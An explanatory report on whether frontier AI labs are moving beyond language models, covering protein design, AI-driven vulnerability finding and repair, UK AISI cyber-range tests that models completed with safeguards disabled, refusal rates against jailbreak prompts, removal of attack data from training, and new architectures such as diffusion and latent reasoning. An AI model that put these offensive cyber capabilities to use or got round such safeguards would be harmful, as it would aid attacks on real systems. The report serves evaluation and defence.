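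Anthropic puts the usual success rate in protein design at 10% to 15%. On RBX1, the target of a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with nine of the 245 entries, and its best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the winner's. The results varied a good deal by target. None of 90 designs bound a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, and only Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers less capable overall than Mythos Preview, succeeded on TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira.

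*Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) attributes the results mainly to ESMFold2, rather than to Claude. ESMFold2 is a new specialised model from the research organisation Biohub, and the prompt told Claude to use it for ranking. Shanehsazzadeh's own data partly support this view. On earlier designs with known results, ESMFold2 scored 0.61 at ranking binders above failures, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3 and about 0.65 for the combination that Claude used. According to Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, every version of Claude had access to the same public tools. The study did not include a group of human experts with the same prompt, tools and budget, so it cannot separate the effect of Claude's decisions from the effect of those resources.

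Horsman thinks perhaps a couple of thousand people could have written the prompt. On this view, Claude made their knowledge usable by people without years of training in the field, while the specialised models still did the hardest parts.

Anthropic's work on analytical chemistry relied less on specialised tools. Claude Opus 5 received raw files from two laboratory instruments, one of them in an undocumented format, and worked out how to read them. It finished within 23 minutes and measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It first reported that four peaks had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. The language model replaced specialist software in this case, though the work covered only one routine sample.

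### GPT-6 designs proteins itself

OpenAI has tried both kinds of model in biology. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small version of GPT-4o that the company trained further on proteins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* presents a language model specialised for life sciences, which eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use since September 2026.

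OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, goes further towards doing without specialised models. GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For one target, the immune receptor IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how a small protein and the receptor might interact, then wrote programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow this interaction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) adds that users could specify features such as the protein's number of spiral sections in plain language.

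In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports uneven results across the targets, with 18 successes for IL-17A and only one for TrkA.

The second experiment tested GPT-6's ability to write sequences. The models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher because the models started from proteins that already worked.

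OpenAI's comparisons with specialised models favour different sides:

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Binders that worked in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Proteins built around a fixed fragment, scored by computer | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Proteins with a requested overall fold, scored by computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
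| Placing small molecules on proteins | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The laboratory result is the only one of the four that comes from real proteins, and the specialised model did better on it. But the 19% comes from the original RFdiffusion paper of 2023, so the designs did not go through the same selection and testing. OpenAI rightly points out that selection has a large effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates would bind. Testing all of them gives a success rate of 5%, but if a good filter picks 100 that include 30 of the binders, the rate is 30% even though the designs are no better.

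An unreleased research model achieved the 43.7% computer score, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. According to らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), OpenAI's claim to match or beat specialised models on many design tasks also refers to that unreleased model.

RFdiffusion is also an old model to compare against. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) announces a faster successor that shares no code with it. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) reports that 36% to 88% of small binders designed with Biohub's models worked, depending on the target. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a model that produced binders for 115 of 127 targets. Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026) puts the figure at 68%, or about 86 targets, perhaps because it used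 a stricter definition of success. Even 86 targets is far more than a test on five. ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025) reports the best computer-scored results among open-source methods for designing binders.

Anthropic's campaign included four of OpenAI's five targets. In that campaign, a language model that could use the newest specialised tools for every step succeeded two to three times as often overall. The laboratories, filters and definitions differed, so the comparison is rough. A better test would put shapes from GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion3 through the same sequence model, filter and laboratory. The evidence so far suggests that a general-purpose model can design protein shapes that work, but specialised tools do it more reliably.

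Predicting the structure of an existing protein is a clearer weakness, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models trail specialised ones there. OpenAI also warns that memorisation may have raised its models' scores on some benchmarks. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with stronger checks for memorisation and concluded that it relied on recall. Ouyang also cites an outside test in which frontier models beat the best automated methods from the early years of CASP, a structure-prediction contest that began in 1994. Those methods were much weaker than AlphaFold 3, and the answers have been public for decades.

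Some researchers are trying to combine the two kinds of model. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen language model to produce a special token that activates a structure-predicting module. The module gets its information about the protein only from the language model's internal representations. This training reduced the language model's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. A larger model might lose less, but adding a scientific skill to a general-purpose model can weaken its other abilities.

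### Data, checking and speed

A specialised model has its clearest advantage when the data look nothing like text. GenCast represents the atmosphere with 84 values at each of about 1.04 million points, or 87 million numbers in total. A language model writing 100 numbers a second would need ten days to write out a 12-hour forecast. Protein design suits language models better because a protein is small, its sequence is already a string of letters, and textbooks and papers explain much of the relevant chemistry and geometry.

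This advantage can shrink if labs add scientific data to their main training. Ouyang believes they have already done this with biology. As with robots, a lab could then stop maintaining a separate model but still pay for the specialised data.

The cost of checking determines how good a model's proposals have to be. If each attempt costs g to generate and c to check, and a share p succeed, then:

cost per success = (g + c) ÷ p

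AlphaEvolve can be economical even if nearly all its attempts fail. If an attempt costs one cent to generate and check, a success rate of one in 1,000 means $10 per success. Laboratory tests are much more expensive. Horsman estimates that Anthropic's tests cost more than $100,000, or about $70 for each of the 1,440 designs. At that price, testing alone costs about $640 per binder if 10.9% of designs succeed, and $200 if 35.1% do. A specialised model that raises the success rate or filters out bad candidates therefore quickly pays for itself. Binding is also only the first test for a drug, and later tests for safety and effects in the body cost far more.

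Weather forecasts are unusual because forecasters can check them every day against observations they already collect. These observations give specialised models a steady supply of new training data and make it easy to see which forecast is best. A language model has little to add to the forecast itself, though it could help people decide how to respond.

Speed matters most when a scientist needs millions of answers. AlphaGenome can score a mutation in about a second on one chip. A person's genome differs from the standard reference at roughly 4.5 million places, so scoring every difference would take 52 days on one chip, or about half a day on 100. A language model that spent a minute reasoning about each difference would need more than eight years. The language model would be more useful for examining the few dozen mutations that AlphaGenome ranked highest. It could compare those predictions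 with published research and suggest an experiment.

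## Is cyber security work a departure from language models?

Cyber security work is mostly not a departure from language models. The frontier labs' best-known security systems run on their main language models, and the specialised part is the ordinary software around them. This resembles AlphaEvolve, in which a language model makes proposals and other programs check them. The work goes beyond language models only in the first of the four senses, by applying the same model to a new domain.

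Microsoft may be an exception. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest, lists Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as a response to the big security models. However, Microsoft is not on the working list of nine frontier labs, and none of the systems below depends on a model of this kind.

### How an AI system finds and repairs a flaw

A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. One common kind occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. For decades, developers have looked for such mistakes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing requires little knowledge of the code, but it can miss a flaw that appears only under a rare combination of conditions.

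The newer systems add a language model, and most work roughly like this:

1. The language model reads the source code, often starting from a recent change, and suggests where the programmer may have made a wrong assumption.
2. Conventional tools, such as fuzzers, debuggers and programs that detect memory errors, test the suggestion.
3. If the tools can reproduce the fault, the system treats it as real. If not, the model revises its hypothesis or drops it.
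4. The model writes a repair. The tools check that the fault has gone and that the program still passes its other tests.
5. A person who maintains the software reviews the repair and decides whether to accept it.

The tests matter because language models raise many plausible false alarms. Suppose a model flags 1,000 places in a large program, and 20 of them contain real flaws. Without tests, the maintainers would read 50 reports for every flaw. If the tests reproduce 15 of the 20 flaws and reject everything else, the maintainers get 15 reports, all of real flaws, and miss the other five.

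In 2024, Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro recent changes to SQLite, a database program found in most phones and browsers, and asked it to look for related mistakes. The model found a memory flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed the day they heard about it, before the code reached an official release. Google's team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which tests a program with many generated inputs, but failed after 150 hours of processor time. By August 2025 the Big Sleep agent had found and reproduced 20 more flaws in widely used open-source software without help. An expert checked each report before Google sent it.

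CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, focuses on repairing security flaws. A repair is harder to check than a flaw, because a change can stop a crash by deleting the feature that crashed. CodeMender therefore runs conventional tests and uses a second language model to compare the old and new code for unintended changes. In its first six months it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every fix before it was submitted.

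The best public comparison of such systems came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams access to their models. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help on real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. The 86% combines the finds of all seven teams, so it overstates what any one system could do. The finalists also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The teams released their systems as open-source software, which anyone can now connect to a newer model.

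Governments and companies have since begun to use frontier models on their own code. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which officials and specialists scanned the government's public code for unknown flaws. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September 2026. It also reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The steps above suggest that this is partly because an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can tell at once whether it does, while a defender has to repair the flaw without breaking anything and then persuade every user to install the update.

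### The UK institute's hardest network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can both attack and defend computer systems. It uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges, where a model must plan an attack, link many steps together and recover from failures. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

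AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed the design, and nobody planted a route for the models to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had beaten it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

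| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be fairly confident that its true success rate under these conditions is above 78%. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

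The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform the same way. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is also easier to search. The models had no internet access.

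A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI considers their position similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version. It also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better scaffolding or human guidance might have helped the models.

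A jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 probably exaggerates how much the models improved. A run counts as a success only if every stage works, so moderate progress at each stage can move the total from almost nothing to almost 100%. The security company Irregular found a large but less dramatic change on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. (Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide.)

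AISI has also raised its estimate of how fast models are improving at cyber security. It tracks the length of the security tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster projection.

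All these scores come from general-purpose models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of improvements in programming and in working independently. If so, a lab that makes these improvements will also make its models better at cyberattacks, even if it never set out to, and will then have to decide who may use that ability.

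### One model under two names

Anthropic releases the same model in two versions with different safeguards. In April 2026 it gave only a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. The two share one underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable's safeguards stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking or sensitive biology, while Mythos drops those restrictions in areas such as security. Anthropic released version 5.2 in the same way in November.

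Anthropic has one model with two sets of rules for using it, so counting model names would wrongly suggest that it has a separate security model. The arrangement keeps the model's security skills available to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Big Sleep, for example, has to trigger a flaw to prove that it is real. But the safeguards also block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to a later update that substantially reduced such mistakes in Fable 5's biology safeguards.

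OpenAI makes a similar division. It rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security, the top level of its risk framework. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating. OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals to security professionals it has approved, and monitors their use.

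For everyone else, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help in a test using prompts designed to get around the rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. OpenAI therefore also needs to notice the failed attempts and restrict the account.

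### Removing the skill from the weights

None of this works once a company publishes its model's weights. People who download them can run the model without the company's monitoring and can train it further to stop refusing. The Beijing start-up Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, publishing the weights in early November. When British and American government institutes tested the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, it helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder.

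Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself by removing material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training. It then compared three models on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the attack material | 90.5% |
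| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The released model still improved by 47.7 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points from the full training. Most of the gain apparently came from training on other things. Kimi's announcement describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once, with better results in every one. A model that has learned to follow a long program, find out why it fails and try again already has many of the skills it needs to exploit a flaw. This supports AISI's view that the skill is a by-product, though dedicated material still added 9.5 points.

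The cut looks larger when measured by the model's failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row without retries, its chance of success would fall from about 37% to 12%. Real agents can retry, so the practical effect is probably smaller.

Moonshot's experiment also tested a fairly weak form of removal. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, so removing attack material from that later training could not undo what K3 had already learned. Removing it before pretraining might do more, but that would be expensive to test, and a developer would have to decide what counts as attack material when a description of a flaw is equally useful for repairing it. Removing enough ordinary programming material to eliminate the model's attack skills would presumably ruin its coding ability. The released K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test,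 almost level with Claude Opus 5.5, but without a score for a version trained on the unfiltered data, it is unclear whether the removal lowered the result.

An attacker could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same hacking test by Moonshot's count. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

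## What might replace the way language models are built?

No new design has replaced the transformer that predicts one token at a time, but frontier labs have started to change parts of it. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both released main models with forms of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other, that need less computation. Google has released language models that generate text by diffusion, but only as experiments. Models that reason without writing text, or that keep learning after release, remain research projects.

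OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their main models, so any claim that one of them has quietly adopted one of these designs is a guess.

### Two costs of the standard design

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query, q, with the key of every token so far. The better the match with token j, the more of that token's value the layer uses:

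weight of token j ∝ exp(q · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons and one of 2,000 tokens requires about 2 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons, and each layer repeats them several times with different queries and keys.

The rest of the network's computing grows only in proportion to the text's length, so attention accounts for little of the total in short texts. In a conventional transformer that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, attention comparisons take up about 2% of the computing at 1,000 tokens, half at 49,000 and 95% at a million.

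The model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. With 32 layers, 2,048 stored numbers per token in each layer and two bytes per number, a million tokens would take up about 131 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100 chip.

Writing one token at a time is also inefficient. For every new token, the chip rereads the model's weights from memory and does very little arithmetic with each one. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Writing for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's computing capacity is idle.

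Companies use the idle capacity by serving many users at once, but this does not make any one answer arrive sooner. A method called speculative decoding speeds up individual answers by having a small model draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, the best versions produce three to six tokens per pass. Any replacement has to compete with this faster version of the standard design.

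### Writing by diffusion

A text diffusion model fills in many tokens at once and then revises them. Most such models learn by restoring hidden words. Training software picks a fraction t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t and asks the network to predict the hidden ones:

loss = (1/t) × sum of −log p over the hidden tokens

The penalty for each token is the same as in ordinary language training. Dividing by t stops heavily hidden passages from dominating the total.

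Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses random tokens instead of blanks. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which builds on the model, describes how it writes:

1. Software fills up to 256 places with random tokens.
2. The network reads all of them together and predicts the right token for each place.
3. The software keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
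4. The process repeats until the text settles, which takes about 12 rounds on average. The model then starts the next block.

DiffusionGemma can revise the start of a block after drafting the end, so it can sometimes correct an early mistake that a standard model could not go back and change. Google DeepMind asked both models to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before showing their working. The standard Gemma 4 model wrote −1, worked through the calculation and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −25 before finishing the block.

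DiffusionGemma generates about 1,500 tokens a second for one user on an H100, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 with speculative decoding. Each DiffusionGemma pass takes nearly three times as long because the network processes 256 tokens at once, but it yields about 20 finished tokens instead of one.

The speed comes at a price in quality. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, which helps to show where the losses come from:

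| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Average tokens written per answer | 7,207 | 5,184 | 4,001 |

In mathematics, retraining the model for diffusion lowered scores by about four points, and writing by diffusion lowered them by another 15. One reason is that the network chooses each token in a round separately. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the network might produce "New Angeles" and have to repair it in a later round. DiffusionGemma also writes shorter reasoning, which probably lowers its scores on hard problems.

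Google has been cautious with text diffusion. In May 2025 it offered a demonstration of Gemini Diffusion with a waiting list (*Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model*, 2025). The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* puts Gemini Diffusion roughly level with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models at the time. According to Willison's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), Google then said nothing more about Gemini Diffusion until it released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. Both models are labelled experimental, and no frontier lab has announced a main product that generates text by diffusion.

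The start-up Inception has taken diffusion further commercially. Its Mercury models serve search, voice and coding products, and dozens of large companies use them, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. In October 2026 it released Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens a second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The result shows that diffusion can compete where speed matters most, but not that it can match the largest models.

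At equal computing power, diffusion models still learn less. A widely cited 2025 study found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much training compute as a standard one to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 small models to check this. The older study had scored models as if they filled in words in a random order, which they never do in practice. Scoring them in the order they actually use reduced the gap to 12.8 times. Training the models to write in blocks from left to right, with separate parts of the network for finished and unfinished text, reduced it further:

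| Tokens per block | Training compute compared with a standard model |
|---|---|
| 32 | 7.8 times |
| 16 | 6.3 times |
| 8 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 3.0 times |

Smaller blocks reduce the compute needed for training because they make the model more like an ordinary left-to-right one, but they also limit how many tokens it can generate at once. The main experiments each used at most 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold in California's law on frontier models, so the gap could be quite different at frontier scale.

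*LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent attempt to train such a model from scratch, a diffusion model with 30 billion parameters trained on 23.5 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, it scored below Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on 14 of 15 tests, averaging 58.6 against 64.4. But Qwen3 had trained on about 50% more tokens, so the comparison was not at equal compute.

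Diffusion would look better if developers ran out of new text. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook standard ones when both were trained repeatedly on the same text. Diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the model has different words to predict each time it sees a passage.

Developers can avoid most of the extra training by converting a finished language model into a diffusion model. DiffusionGemma's conversion used less than 10% of the tokens that went into Gemma 4, and *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes converted models with up to 100 billion parameters. Diffusion is then an additional step after standard training, so a lab still needs a standard language model first.

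Diffusion can also be uneconomical for a large service. DiffusionGemma produces more text per chip than Gemma 4 only up to about 32 simultaneous users. Beyond that, the chip has little idle capacity left, so diffusion's extra arithmetic reduces its output. Google DeepMind had not yet optimised the model for many users, so the limit may rise. For now, diffusion mainly suits customers who will pay for quick replies, such as those building voice assistants.

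### Cheaper attention

Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a table of fixed size, S. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention updates the table for each token in two steps:

S′ = S with each row reduced by its own forgetting rate

S = S′ + βk(v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

The term S′ᵀk is the value the table currently returns for the key k. The layer subtracts it from the new value v and writes only the difference, scaled by β. Suppose a document first puts a meeting on Monday and later moves it to Thursday. The table returns "Monday" for the meeting's key, so the update removes "Monday" and adds "Thursday". Older kinds of linear attention added the new value to the old one, which left a blend of the two.

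The work per token now stays the same however long the text is, but a fixed table cannot hold everything. A table of 128 by 128 numbers takes up as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens, so it may lose a phone number mentioned 500,000 tokens ago. Most developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. A hybrid with three linear layers for every full one cuts the stored keys and values by about 75%, but its full layers still do four times the work when the text doubles in length.

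State-space models, such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family combines Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Nvidia reported that the smallest version, released in December 2025, produced long outputs 3.3 times as fast as a Qwen3 model of similar size.

Hybrids have much better results at equal compute than diffusion does. In 2025 Moonshot trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid, Kimi Linear, and a full-attention model in the same way on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid did better on short and long texts, and produced up to six times as much text per second on million-token inputs. These training runs used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest runs behind Wang and colleagues' estimates for diffusion. Moonshot ran the comparison itself, but others have also found its technique, Kimi Delta Attention, useful. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*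 (2026) reports that it improved mathematics scores by about two to six points over Gated DeltaNet, an earlier form of linear attention.

Moonshot then used the design in its main product, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. It has three linear attention layers for every full attention layer, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*. Moonshot says K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. That figure covers every change to the architecture, data and training, so the share due to attention is unknown. At its release in July 2026, K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

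Moonshot is not on the working list of nine frontier labs, though K3 probably meets the one-year definition. Alibaba, which is on the list, introduced a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, used the same approach in its main Qwen3.5 models in early 2026, and is still developing it. *FlashQLA* (2026), a paper on running Gated DeltaNet across many chips, cites an Alibaba report from August on the architecture of Qwen3.8-Next.

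DeepSeek has reduced the same computation in a different way. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small scoring module that needs little compute picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and the main attention uses only those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, this can reduce the main attention's comparisons for the last token by a factor of more than 60.

MiniMax built its M1 model as a hybrid, with linear attention in most layers, but went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025. It had found weaknesses in the hybrid's multi-step reasoning that became clear only in larger models, and the supporting software was immature. MiniMax's hybrid had only one full-attention layer in eight and did not correct old entries in its table, so its results do not necessarily conflict with Moonshot's. The software is also improving. Moonshot's published code for Kimi Delta Attention processes prompts about twice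 as fast as the standard open-source version.

Hybrids change the network's architecture, so they go beyond the standard language model in the fourth sense. But they still learn by predicting the next token, go through the same later training and do the same jobs. A lab that adopts one is therefore building a language model more cheaply rather than moving into another kind of AI.

### Reasoning without words

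When a language model writes out a chain of thought, it reduces thousands of internal numbers to a single token at every step. Latent reasoning skips this reduction and continues with the numbers themselves.

In a looped model, the same layers run several times before the model outputs a token:

h_{i+1} = f(h_i, x)

Here x is the input, h_i is the model's internal state after i loops, and f is the repeated block of layers. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 loops it runs as many layers as a 132-layer network but stores the weights of only eight. Developers can give hard problems more loops without training a larger model.

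The strongest language result of 2025 came from ByteDance's Ouro models. ByteDance trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens and reported that they matched standard models with up to 12 billion parameters, though the larger Ouro has only 2.6 billion. The larger Ouro loops through its layers four times, so it uses about as much compute per token as a 10-billion-parameter model and saves mostly memory. The Ouro models also trained on different data from the standard models, so the result does not show whether looping makes better use of the same compute.

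Another method feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input, in place of a word. Meta's researchers tried this with Coconut in 2024. Coconut scored 97% on a logic test that requires planning, while a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5%. On school mathematics, Coconut scored 34% and the other model scored 43%. Reasoning in internal states may suit problems where the model has to keep several possibilities open, while written steps help with exact calculation.

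Small recursive models apply the idea to puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which a Samsung researcher published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a list of working numbers, updates the numbers several times, and then uses them to improve the draft. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract grid puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It beat most large language models of the time, but leading models have since passed 80% on the harder test. TRM cannot read or write language and has to train on each type of puzzle, so its results are weak evidence that this approach could replace a general-purpose model.

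Dubois describes smaller changes to what a standard model learns to predict. Training it to predict several future tokens at once improved results on a programming test by about 15%. DeepSeek, a frontier lab, has already adopted this in its main model, DeepSeek-V3. A newer method, NextLat, trains a transformer to also predict its own next internal state. Unlike the world models that need records of actions, it can still learn from ordinary internet text.

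Energy-based language models also refine an answer internally. The network gives each pair of a context x and a possible continuation y a score called energy, E(x, y), which should be low when the two fit together. The model starts with a random y and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy:

y ← y − α∇_y E(x, y)

A 2025 paper on Energy-Based Transformers reported that these models improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as training data increased. But each training step needs several times as much compute, the models in the paper had fewer than a billion parameters, and they have not beaten standard models at equal compute.

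No frontier lab has said that its main model reasons in latent space. Written reasoning is hard to displace because it can run to thousands of steps, developers can teach it with written examples, and reinforcement learning already works well with it. Latent reasoning loops have to run one after another, which slows training. Developers also cannot read latent reasoning, so a model that used it would be harder to monitor.

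### Learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay the same after training. The model can use new information in its current input but doesn't retain it after the conversation ends. Products with a "memory" usually save notes as text and add them to later prompts.

Google's Titans, introduced at the turn of 2025, has a memory that is itself a small neural network and changes while the model reads. For each token, the model checks how badly the memory predicts the token's value from its key:

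error = |M(k) − v|²

It then adjusts the memory's weights to reduce the error. A surprising token produces a large error and so a large change, and the memory gradually forgets older material. The update in Kimi Delta Attention is a simple case of this method, a single correction step on a memory that consists of one table. Models that people already use therefore learn in a limited way as they read.

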